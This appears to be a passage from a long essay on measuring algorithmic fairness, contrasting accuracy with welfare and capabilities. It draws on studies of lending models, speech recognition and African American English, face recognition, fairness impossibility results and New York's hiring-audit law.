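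A second rule, equal opportunity, requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group's good borrowers (those who would repay). It can do the same kind of damage. It can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule, if the bank was already lending to a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's. Neither rule is better in every case. A bank that simply maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score in this model, but only because Liu and colleagues assume that any loan profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. That assumption might not hold for a lender that makes its money from late fees.

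They also ran the model on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003, with Black and white borrowers as the groups. Neither rule lowered Black borrowers' average score when a default cost the bank ten times what a repayment earned, but demographic parity lowered it when a default cost only four times as much as a repayment earned. The bank approves more loans when defaults cost less, and applying that higher approval rate to both groups then means lending to people who are likely to default.

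Liu and colleagues find that a fairness rule that increases lending does good in more situations when the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay, because the bank then lends that group too little. People often propose such rules because they suspect this bias. Liu and colleagues also suggest that a bank with a good model of outcomes could skip the fairness rule and directly maximise the disadvantaged group's average score, up to a limit on lost profit. In the example above, the bank would lend to 50% of the group if it could afford to.

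Their model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged on average. The results may differ over a longer period. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier model of hiring, also by Hu and Chen, in which demographic parity in a temporary labour market leads to fair results in the permanent one. Later researchers have studied repeated decisions in more detail. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) is about guaranteeing the later effects of a decision. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) builds on work about how people's qualifications change under repeated decisions and how a system that is fair in training can become unfair in use.

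None of these studies asked people about their well-being. Positive labels and credit scores are things people can use, so by the definitions of political philosophy they are closer to resources than to welfare. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) reviews several papers of this kind, in which researchers define people's utility, for example by assigning fixed benefits and harms to each outcome. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) continues this line of work. These measures still improve on accuracy because they depend on the consequences of predictions. But to measure happiness or satisfied preferences, researchers would have to find out what people feel or want, which is a well-known problem for welfare theories.

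### Cheerful people and people who are hard to please

Sen's example of a cheerful disabled man is a problem for any welfare measure based on happiness. Sen thought the man had a claim to help, but a society that equalises happiness owes him nothing, even if he is content only because he accepts his disability as a just punishment for a past life.

A related worry is that people may have adaptive preferences, scaled down to fit poor prospects. Someone with a strong regional accent may have given up on voice assistants years ago and no longer mind. A satisfaction survey could then find no difference between her and a user whom the software understands perfectly, and the company would look fair because years of poor service had lowered her expectations.

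The opposite problem arises with people who are hard to please. Sen imagined people who need champagne and caviar to reach the level of happiness that others get from a sandwich and a beer. Equalising happiness would mean giving them more money. Similarly, a company that equalised satisfaction with its dictation software might work hardest for its most demanding customers.

Sen also argued that some claims of justice aren't about well-being. A woman can demand the same pay as the men in her job because she does the same work, without showing that lower pay makes her unhappy. Lazar and Stone's complaint about unequal predictions is similar, and no measure of welfare would capture either claim.

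Even without these problems, it is hard to compare one person's welfare with another's. Economists often infer utilities from people's choices between gambles, but this method fixes only the relative spacing of each person's numbers. *Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq, 2021) gives an example with two sets of preferences over three ways of life. The first assigns them utilities of 1, 3 and 5, and the second 1, 5 and 4. Multiplying the first set by 50 or adding 10 to the second is legitimate, because neither changes what anyone would choose. But the multiplication alone makes people with the first preferences seem better off whichever way of life each person has, and the addition alone makes people with the second seem better off.

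### Asking what people prefer

Adler and Decancq think economists can compare people's well-being by looking at their preferences together with their circumstances. Their first principle is that two people with the same circumstances and the same preferences are equally well off. Their second is that people are better off in the circumstances they prefer. They defend the second principle on grounds of autonomy, since an official who overrules someone's preference substitutes a different view of what makes that person's life go well.

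One measure that fits both principles is equivalent income. Write $y$ for a person's income and $b$ for the rest of their circumstances, such as their health. The researcher picks a reference value $\tilde{b}$, for instance perfect health, and looks for the income $y^*$ at which the person would be indifferent between the two situations:

$$(y, b) \; I \; (y^*, \tilde{b})$$

$I$ means "is exactly as good, by this person's own preferences, as". Suppose two people earn $40,000 and have the same painful illness. One would give up up to $10,000 a year to be healthy, and the other only $2,000. Their equivalent incomes are $30,000 and $38,000, so the first person is worse off.

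Equivalent income answers part of Sen's objection. The disabled man may be cheerful and still badly want to be able to get about. If he would give up $15,000 of a $40,000 income for that, his equivalent income is $25,000. The measure therefore reflects his lack of mobility, which a happiness survey would miss. Adler and Decancq make a similar point about life satisfaction. An optimist may report a higher score than a pessimist even when both would rather have the pessimist's life. In one study they cite, the people least satisfied with their lives had better health and nicer houses than the people with the lowest equivalent incomes.

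Adaptive preferences are harder to deal with. If the man has stopped wanting to get about, he would pay nothing to do so, and his equivalent income is his full $40,000. Adler and Decancq allow researchers to "launder" preferences first, replacing them with what people would want if they were well informed and consistent. This helps if the woman who gave up on voice assistants doesn't know how well they work for other people. It doesn't help if the man knows what he is missing and is content without it. The researcher must then either stop deferring to his preferences or risk taking advantage of his good nature. Adler and Decancq don't say how far laundering should go, and there may be no general answer.

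The comparison between people also depends on which reference value for health the researcher chooses. A different value could reverse which of two people counts as better off. Adler and Decancq accept this and say that the choice should rest on an ethical theory. Their method makes the comparison consistent and shows where the value judgement comes in, but it doesn't measure differences in welfare the way a thermometer measures temperature.

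A fairness audit can often avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's. Suppose a company wants to know whether speakers of African American English (AAE) would be better off with a keyboard that is 80% accurate and sometimes insulting or one that is 75% accurate and never insulting. It can let a few hundred of them use both and ask which they would keep. To answer this question, it needs to compare welfare between people only if the AAE speakers disagree. But it has to make such comparisons to find out whether AAE speakers are worse off than its other customers, which is what most fairness rules require.

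### Whether anyone can check

Lundgard rates welfare measures as sensitive but not public. This seems right for happiness and preferences, though Sen's cheerful man shows that a measure can be sensitive to the wrong differences. Outsiders can't observe happiness or preferences directly. If someone says they would give up $10,000 for better health, a stranger has little evidence beyond that person's word. An auditor can repeat a survey and publish the questions, but equivalent incomes also depend on a reference value and on any laundering the researcher has done, and few members of the public could follow either.

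The rating doesn't fit the outcomes that fairness researchers use. Records show whether a borrower defaulted or a patient recovered, and anyone who has them can count the cases. The cost-weighted totals of 60 and 92 are just as easy to check once the costs are published. Anyone who disputes the choice of 5 and 1 can recalculate the totals with their own numbers.

These outcomes are easier to check partly because they leave out much of what welfare includes. A default may bankrupt one borrower, while another may only have to ask a parent for money. An outcome can also be easy to observe but a poor measure of well-being, as medical spending was for the health systems that used it to measure need.

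A fairness evaluation has to establish what difference a prediction made, but even a recorded outcome shows only what happened. Sen drew a similar contrast between total utility, which could in principle be observed, and marginal utility, which depends on what would have happened if the person had had more. A bank can tell from its records that a borrower defaulted, but not whether she would have been better off without the loan, or how the applicants it refused would have done with one. Liu and colleagues could answer these questions because they had assumed a formula for how loans change credit scores. A regulator would need an experiment, or a model that the bank's critics would accept.

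## Evidence on whether higher accuracy makes people better off

If accuracy is a resource, or at least a reliable sign of how people fare, then people should be better off when a system becomes more accurate for them. Critics of this measure expect that in some cases people won't be better off. The disagreement is about facts, and a few studies bear on it, most of them about Black Americans who use language software.

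Whether higher accuracy makes people better off seems to depend on what the software is for. A dictation program or voice assistant has to understand a person, and its prediction is correct if it matches what they said. Almost nobody wants to be misheard. Autocomplete and chatbots produce language on a person's behalf or address them, and many people might not want software to imitate the way they talk, even if it does so accurately.

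### Speech recognition and AAE

The best-known measurement of who gets misheard is now a historical one. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, took recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans and ran them through speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They matched the recordings on length and on the speaker's age and gender, and compared the machine transcripts with human ones. Their measure was the word error rate:

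$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the machine replaced, $D$ the number it dropped, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number the person said. If someone says "he a pastor" and the machine writes "he's a faster", two of the three words are wrong and the rate is 67%.

The five speech recognisers had an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's was the most accurate and Apple's the least, but each had nearly double the error rate for Black speakers. The practical difference was larger than the difference in error rates. If a transcript is useless once more than half its words are wrong, then 23% of the Black speakers' recordings gave a useless transcript, about 14 times the 1.6% for white speakers.

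The racial gap was larger where Black speakers used more features of AAE. In rural Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used many of them, the median error rate was 38%. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few, it was 20%, about the same as for white speakers in Sacramento. The recognisers' vocabularies included at least 98% of the words that Black speakers used, and the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. So the gap probably came from how the systems processed the sounds of AAE, and Koenecke and colleagues recommended training them on more AAE speech. The resource view describes this situation well, since some people were getting much less of something useful and companies knew how to give them more.

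Those five systems are long out of date, but newer ones still show the gap. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, studied software that assesses tutors from transcripts of what they say. On human transcripts, the Black tutors' teaching talk was of higher quality, but on machine transcripts that advantage disappeared. Further training on Black speech reduced the bias in both the recogniser and the assessments but did not remove it. Accuracy mattered to these tutors because somebody was going to judge their work from the transcripts, even though they weren't dictating anything and might never have seen the transcripts themselves.

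A low error rate can also hide harmful errors. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of medical dictation published in April 2026, cites an evaluation in which software got about 7.4% of words wrong and professional transcribers got 0.4% wrong. Many of the software's errors were clinically significant, such as wrong drug names and measurements. Word error rate counts a missing "um" the same as a missing "not". Two groups of patients could therefore have the same error rate even if most of one group's errors were in the names of its medicines, perhaps because the software wasn't trained on the way its members pronounce them.

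### What it is like to be misheard

Error rates don't measure how a mistake affects the speaker. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to keep a diary of their experiences with voice technology for two weeks. When it made mistakes, 77% felt frustrated, 52% angry and about a third anxious. A fifth said their race came to mind.

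Of the participants, 93% had changed the way they talked to get better results. Two thirds said doing so bothered them, and a sixth said it made them self-conscious. A young woman from Baltimore said the technology didn't feel inclusive "when I have to change how I speak and who I am".

These percentages don't describe Black users in general, because Mengesha and colleagues recruited only people who had experienced errors and believed that the way they spoke was the cause. The study also had no white participants for comparison. One man's phone called the wrong person, which would annoy anyone, and the researchers accept that misdialling may be equally common for everyone. Even in this group, only 54% agreed that they had to adjust their speech because the technology doesn't understand people of their race, and about a third disagreed, most of them strongly.

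Cunningham and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of adjustment as "invisible labor". They found that AAE speakers often adapt their speech without waiting for the software to fail, and that having to do so leaves them frustrated and alienated.

The work people do to make themselves understood can distort an accuracy audit. Suppose a company measures its voice assistant on customers' real requests. One customer has learned to slow down, avoid slang and put on a mainstream accent, and the assistant now understands 95% of what she asks. It also understands 95% of what her white neighbour asks, though he speaks as he normally does. The audit shows no gap because her extra effort has closed it. Koenecke and colleagues avoided this problem by using recordings of people talking to an interviewer. Their figures show how well the recognisers handled ordinary speech, which is closer to how the customer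 would want to speak if she didn't have to adjust.

### An experiment with scripted mistakes

*Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel et al., 2023) reports an experiment designed to isolate the effect of errors, which a diary can't separate from everything else in someone's life. Microaggressions are small, everyday slights, intended or not, that communicate something negative about a person's race. Being asked to repeat oneself is a common example, and the experiment tested whether it has the same effect when a machine asks.

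They recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans who regularly used voice technology, and told them they were testing a new voice assistant. In fact, a researcher on a video call played prepared replies to a fixed series of requests, so participants' accents didn't affect how accurate the replies were. They randomly assigned each participant to a version that got five of 14 replies wrong (35.7%) or one that got one of 14 wrong (7.1%). When participants asked for "Hello" by Lionel Richie, the less accurate version announced Adele's song of that name. When they asked for a 30-second timer, it set one for 13 seconds.

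Afterwards, everyone filled in standard questionnaires about their mood, self-esteem and opinion of the assistant. Black participants who used the worse version were more self-conscious than those who used the better one. Their mood was less positive, and they thought less well of themselves and of the social groups they belonged to. They also rated the assistant lower, at 4.46 on average compared with 5.30. The mistakes hardly affected white participants, except that their self-esteem was also lower, though by less than Black participants'. They rated the worse version slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

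Black participants randomly assigned to the version with fewer errors felt better on nearly every measure than those assigned to the worse version. Because assignment was random, anything other than the errors is unlikely to explain the difference, so this is good evidence that accuracy matters to well-being.

The experiment is equally good evidence against using equal accuracy as a sign of equal well-being. Black and white participants with the worse version experienced the same mistakes, so an auditor would have reported equality, yet the mistakes affected them differently. This illustrates Sen's point about conversion. Wenzel and colleagues attribute the difference to participants' past experiences. Someone whom white people have often misunderstood or ignored may hear another instance of it in "I didn't quite get that", while someone without that history hears a faulty device.

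The ratings also suggest that the remedy is more accuracy. With the better version, which made almost no errors, Black participants rated the assistant 5.30 on average and white participants rated it 4.77, so on this measure, at least, Black users were no worse off than white users. Cutting everyone's errors would have done Black users the most good, whereas equalising errors at a high rate would have left them worse off. This is a reason to consider how many errors the most affected people get, even when the gap between groups is zero.

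The size of the effect is uncertain because each combination of race and version had only about 27 people. Participants answered the questions straight after a short session, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts a day or builds up over years. The researchers also took the 35.7% figure from work on word error rates and applied it to whole replies. An assistant can mishear a word and still give the right forecast, so real assistants may have failed Black users less often than the fake one did. Finally, the experiment grouped people by race rather than dialect, and some Black participants may not speak AAE.

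### Software that talks like its users

Lundgard's keyboard case was about a system that speaks. Five years later, *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) put his question to 104 Black Americans who were familiar with AAE. The survey covered seven settings, including assistants for work and personal tasks, a customer-service chatbot, an educational avatar, and autocomplete for emails and text messages. For each setting, participants chose whether the software should always use mainstream English, always use AAE, detect and match the user's own variety, or offer a switch between the two. They could also say they didn't mind as long as it worked.

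Most people chose either mainstream English or the switch. Mainstream English was the most popular choice for email. People were more willing to let the software detect and match how they write in text messages than elsewhere. This matters for Lundgard's argument because his example was text messages. Suggesting AAE words to someone who is already using them in a text is more welcome than he feared, though it would not be in an email to their boss.

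Accuracy can capture part of what people want from software that uses African American English (AAE). If a woman writes AAE to her sister and mainstream English to her manager, a keyboard that predicts her next word correctly in both will change its style when she does. But some people want a setting that lets them decide for themselves when the software uses AAE. Accuracy doesn't measure whether they have that control, because a program could guess their preference correctly every time without letting them choose.

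Sandoval and colleagues also tested whether language models write AAE well enough that people would want it. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral continued passages from interviews with Black Americans, tweets in AAE, and mainstream radio interviews. Without knowing which continuations were real and which were generated, 228 Black American annotators rated both on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

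For the interviews, the annotators gave GPT-4o-mini an average of 1.18 on whether the text contained features of AAE, and gave the real speakers only 0.18. They also thought the model sounded more like a Black American, at 1.01 compared with 0.39. An engineer might take this as a triumph, but it could also mean that the model was overdoing it. (The real tweets scored −0.57 for features of AAE. That is a warning for any study that treats a collection of tweets as a sample of the dialect, as the 2018 autocomplete experiment did.)

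On average, the annotators did not find the models' AAE mocking or offensive. The main exception was Llama 3's continuations of tweets, which scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for the real tweets. Some individual reactions were also strong. In one reply, Mixtral spelled "that's" as "dat's" and "I" as "ah", and an annotator agreed as strongly as the scale allowed that the reply was making fun of Black speech. A keyboard with a million users would upset many people even if it rarely produced such text.

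Sandoval and colleagues also gave the models real examples of AAE to imitate, because without examples the models often ignored the instruction or refused. A commercial chatbot that a user asks to "talk like me" may do worse without such examples.

### Two agents and a video quiz

People may say they want one thing in a survey but respond differently when a machine addresses them in AAE. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) reports parallel experiments with 498 AAE speakers and 487 speakers of queer slang, a vocabulary shared by many LGBTQ+ Americans, much of it from AAE and drag culture.

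Participants watched two short videos designed to test attention, then answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For one video, an agent offered help in mainstream English, and for the other, an agent offered it in the participant's own variety. Participants could accept each offer or work out the answer themselves, and the researchers counted how often they accepted. The researchers had written the agents' lines in advance with the help of GPT-4, and kept only those that at least four out of five raters recognised as the right variety.

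The agents never gave an answer, only a friendly phrase and moderately confident wording such as "I would say it's". So neither agent could be more accurate than the other, which means any difference in people's reactions had to come from how the agents talked.

The table gives the results as standardised differences, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. A positive number means a better result for the mainstream agent. The researchers analysed only participants who noticed the intended difference in style, about 400 in each group.

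| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the agent | 0.12 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trust | 0.19 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Less frustration | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Feeling of a social presence | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| Preference between the two | 0.44 | 0.01 (not significant) |

AAE speakers preferred the mainstream agent, and trusted and relied on it slightly more. Queer slang speakers had no overall preference. They found the slang agent more frustrating but felt more socially connected to it. The paper's abstract says that queer slang speakers also relied more on the mainstream agent, but that difference could be due to chance. Basoah and colleagues had predicted the opposite on almost every measure, because earlier research suggested that people like machines that talk as they do.

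The setting probably explains some of this. A quiz about facts is closer to a work task than to a chat with friends, and Sandoval and colleagues' respondents also tended to prefer mainstream English for formal tasks. The researchers also asked their questions in mainstream English, so an agent that replied in AAE may have seemed out of place. Greater reliance isn't a benefit in itself, because someone who accepts more suggestions from a machine that is often wrong will be worse off.

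The reason AAE speakers disliked the AAE agent matters for the dispute over accuracy. If they disliked it because it spoke AAE badly, better models would solve the problem and accuracy would be a fair guide to progress. If they thought a machine shouldn't speak AAE at all, a better imitation wouldn't help and could even make things worse. Participants' comments support both explanations. Some called the agent unnatural or said it sounded like a joke. One objected to a machine talking this way, especially if its programmers weren't Black, which is a complaint about who made the software and not about its fluency. Basoah and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, suggesting that people treat a dialect as belonging to a community and that a language model can't be a member. But some participants found the AAE agent more fun, and others objected to it because they considered AAE improper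 English.

### Autocorrect and the red line

Both complaints also appear in a smaller, more detailed study of writing software. For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them write. Each participant spent three minutes typing gossip as if texting a best friend. They discussed how Google Docs responded to the text, and then ChatGPT generated a continuation meant to match their style.

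The participants' complaints about correction came from not being understood. Autocorrect changed slang they had typed on purpose, and spellcheckers underlined their names in red. One man had seen software mark his middle name as a mistake. A graduate student said she hated the red line and felt self-conscious about words she knew were right. More accuracy would clearly help here, because a spellchecker that recognised these names and words would leave them alone.

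Participants had mixed opinions about ChatGPT imitating African American English. One gave it "A for effort". Another compared its slang to films from the 1970s and called it "almost disrespectful" for the program to speak in her voice. She said that it used the slang wrongly, and also that hearing her community's language repeated back to her didn't feel good. She said she would be comfortable with such software if somebody from her community had made it. Two others thought the tools would be more inclusive if they could converse in African American English.

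Many participants also valued the tools' help with sounding professional in work emails and job applications, where conforming to mainstream English could get them hired. Some were uneasy that conforming had this advantage, and one worried that children would grow up thinking there was only one correct way to speak. A welfare measure would have trouble with this case because each writer may be better off accepting a correction, even though the spread of such corrections makes AAE look less acceptable to everyone.

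The interviews can't show how common any of these views is, because there were 13 participants, most of them graduates whom the lead researcher found through social media and group chats. They do show that a person can want to be understood without wanting to be copied.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models, which score possible replies so that developers can train chatbots to give the kind people prefer. They measured accuracy as how often each model gave the higher score to the reply that a benchmark marks as better. When they translated the texts into African American English (AAE), accuracy fell for all 17 models, by four percentage points on average. In one case, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. The model correctly preferred a refusal in mainstream English, but in AAE it preferred a reply that gave out a PIN. This is a failure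 of understanding, and it is hard to think of a theory of well-being on which it makes AAE speakers better off.

Mire and colleagues also found that the models steered conversations towards mainstream English, even when the user wrote in AAE. They count this as a bias, but it is less clear that it makes users worse off. Many of the people in Sandoval and colleagues' survey would have chosen mainstream English, at least for formal tasks, though they might still resent a company that chose it for them. The size of the bias is uncertain, since these tests used rule-based translations that can sound artificial. On pairs of human-written texts, only six of the 17 models gave the mainstream version a higher score on average.

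### How much of Lundgard's question remains

Lundgard left it open whether AAE speakers would welcome better predictions. He was right that a correct prediction can be unwelcome, since some people clearly take offence. But most of the annotators' average ratings were on the inoffensive side, and survey respondents were relatively open to AAE in text messages, where he had expected problems. Across these studies, people care about the occasion, who made the software and whether they can turn it off.

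His question about accuracy itself is still open. None of these studies gave AAE speakers two keyboards that differed in accuracy and let them use both for their own messages. Sandoval and colleagues asked about software in general terms, and the quiz agents had no accuracy to vary. Someone might tell a survey that they want mainstream suggestions, then find after a month that they prefer the keyboard that predicts their slang because it saves them typing. Someone else might find the slang suggestions amusing in the first week and grating by the fourth.

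The models that annotators rated in these studies were small or are now old, and newer ones may well write better AAE. That would resolve the complaint about quality, but not the objection that chatbots shouldn't use AAE because it isn't theirs.

### Who gains from better face recognition

Accuracy is harder to defend as a measure of well-being in face recognition, because the person being recognised is often not the person using the system. Research on face recognition also began with concern about unequal performance. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

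The companies responded quickly. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped from 20.8% to 1.5% in Microsoft's program, from 34.5% to 4.1% in Face++, made by the Chinese company Megvii, and from 34.7% to 17% in IBM's. This is one of the clearest cases of an audit leading to better accuracy. The benefit to darker-skinned women is less obvious, because few people need a program to identify their gender, though being misclassified as a man can be insulting.

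Programs that identify individuals also improved. In 2018, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the best program it tested failed in 0.2% of searches through a database of photographs, down from 4% four years earlier. In 2019, it found that many programs still produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some demographic groups as for others, though the differences were much smaller in some of the most accurate programs.

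When police use face recognition to look for suspects, false matches and missed matches affect people differently. Everyone except the real offender has an interest in fewer false matches. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches after a program wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to security footage. They held him for about 30 hours.

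A missed match is different because it can be good for the person the police are looking for. If that person has robbed someone, the victim has a strong claim to a program that works, and Black Americans are victims of crime too. But the police can also use the program to identify protesters or find someone with an unpaid fine. Nabil Hassein, a software developer, argued in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) that Black people have no reason to help make such systems better at recognising them, given how the police treat them. On this view, the old error rates accidentally protected Black people, and equal accuracy would remove that protection.

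Better accuracy can increase the number of false matches if it leads to more searches. Suppose a police department runs 1,000 searches a year and 5% of them point to the wrong person, producing 50 innocent suspects. The department then buys a program that is wrong only 2% of the time. Officers trust it more, so they begin using it for minor offences and run 5,000 searches a year, producing 100 innocent suspects. If the police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a large share of those suspects will be Black, even if the program is equally accurate for every race.

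A more accurate program's effect on people depends on the limits on its use, which no accuracy figure describes. A defender of accuracy can fairly blame the police here rather than the program, but the solution would still be a limit on use. A department could keep the better program and use it only for serious crimes, and then everyone would gain. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition match. That rule protects people whom the program misidentifies, and it would have protected Williams in 2020 without any improvement in the software.

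## Whether one measure can be both public and sensitive

Accuracy's main advantage over capabilities is supposed to be that anyone can check it. Lundgard's table lists "Yes" under publicity for the measures used in machine learning and "Yes?" for capability measures. The plain "Yes" overstates how public fairness audits are in practice, and the question mark is unnecessary for some capabilities.

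### Several numbers that cannot agree

Auditors can rank every group by accuracy alone, but most also use error rates and calibration. These two measures conflict when the underlying rates differ between groups, as they did in the dispute over COMPAS.

Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a short formula. Write $p$ for the share of a group with a positive outcome, PPV for the share of flags that are correct, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates:

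$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The formula follows from counting. The last factor is the share of positive people that the system flags. The middle factor is the number of wrong flags for each correct one, which is one quarter if 80% of flags are correct. The first factor adjusts for how many positive and negative people are in the group.

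In the earlier example, half of Group A and a fifth of Group C have a positive outcome. If the system misses 20% of the positives in each group, and 80% of its flags are correct in each, the false positive rate is 1 × ¼ × 0.8 = 20% in Group A and ¼ × ¼ × 0.8 = 5% in Group C. If a flag leads to detention, an innocent member of Group A is four times as likely to be wrongly detained as one in Group C. An engineer who equalizes the false positive rates has to let either the miss rate or the share of correct flags differ between the groups, unless the system stops making mistakes.

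Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They wanted scores to be calibrated in each group. They also wanted people with a positive outcome to have the same average score, $y$, in both groups, and people with a negative outcome to have the same average score, $x$. If scores are calibrated, ten people who each score 0.3 include three with a positive outcome, so a group's average score equals its share of positives:

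$$p = p\,y + (1-p)\,x \quad\Rightarrow\quad (1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y)$$

For Group A this gives $x = 1-y$, and for Group C it gives $x = \tfrac{1}{4}(1-y)$. Both equations hold only if $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, meaning the system predicts every outcome perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a system can even come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' underlying rates are nearly the same.

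Each figure is still as easy to check, but people who have checked them all can disagree about which group is worse off, or by how much. *Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026) describes an invented system that selects unemployed people for job coaching. The system is 77% accurate for white job seekers and 72% accurate for Black job seekers, a gap of five points. It gives coaching to 88% of the white group and 67% of the Black group, a gap of 21 points. In the white group, 69% get coaching and then find a job, compared with 46% of the Black group, a gap of 23 points. A company that wanted to look fair would report the accuracy, which has the smallest gap.

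Kandul and colleagues also report that the system selected 78% and 69% of the people in each group who would find a job after coaching. These two numbers appear to be mislabelled. If 88 of every 100 white job seekers got coaching and 69 of them found a job, then 78% is the success rate among those selected. The other figures imply that the system selected roughly 95% and 87% of those who would succeed. Any reader can find this error with simple arithmetic, which is an advantage of public numbers. But most job seekers wouldn't look for it, and researchers who study fairness measures missed it.

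### The index problem

Rawls's primary goods present the same difficulty. If one group of citizens has more income and another has better access to positions of authority, deciding which is worse off requires an index that weighs the two goods. Allan Gibbard complained in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1979) that Rawls did not adequately explain how to construct one, and proposed a version of the difference principle that uses only a partial ordering instead of an index. Douglas Blair returned to the problem in *The Primary-Goods Indexation Problem in Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1988).

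The difficulty is in choosing the weights. If an index weighs income and authority as each person does, it measures how well people's preferences are satisfied, which Rawls wanted to avoid. An index with the same weights for everybody will sometimes rate people as better off with one set of goods when they would prefer another.

Rawls avoided much of this by requiring equal basic liberties before the Difference Principle applies, so that nobody has to weigh liberty against money. Nussbaum, whom Lundgard quotes, thinks Rawls avoided the rest by ranking people on income and wealth alone, because with mixed goods "it would be unclear who is least well-off". That gives Pogge the complete ranking he asks for, but it leaves out most of the list that was supposed to make primary goods a better measure than income.

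The same is true of accuracy. An auditor gets a complete ranking by reporting accuracy alone, but only a partial one by reporting four figures. Combining the four into a weighted score makes the ranking complete again, but someone has to choose the weights, and critics object to capability measures for the same reason.

### What New York employers published

People can check a figure only if someone publishes it. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms when its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that screen candidates with an automated tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

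The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is the share of a sex or racial group that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group it selects at the highest rate. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that score candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The ratio should be even easier to check than accuracy, because it doesn't depend on a label.

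Five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers looked for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't conclude that the roughly 95% of employers without a posted report were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this ambiguity, since a missing report might mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or has completed an audit without publishing it.

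Employers may have good reason to withhold an unfavourable audit. By the paper's calculation, the fines come to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Nearly all the ratios in the posted audits were above 0.8. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that the researchers suspect employers posted favourable audits and withheld the others. If so, a job seeker who read every published ratio would get too favourable a picture of hiring software, even if all the ratios were correct.

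In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found that the published ratios were often hard to trust. They spent hundreds of hours collecting all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, and ended up with 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit at the same web address, so the old one was no longer there.

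Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit reports many ratios, and a single low one is enough to count the audit in the 53%. Another 54%, overlapping with the first group, contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition because no group can have a higher rate than the group with the highest rate. Usually this happened because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when looking for the highest rate. Professionals calculated the ratio in different ways even though it is one of the simplest fairness measures.

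Some of the numbers had little to do with hiring. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real records. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. The law also lets auditors pool records from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants.

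Missing information about applicants was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some of the people the tool had assessed. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above didn't state their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 150 women and their ratio is 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio is 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds wherever an audit gave the number of missing people, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

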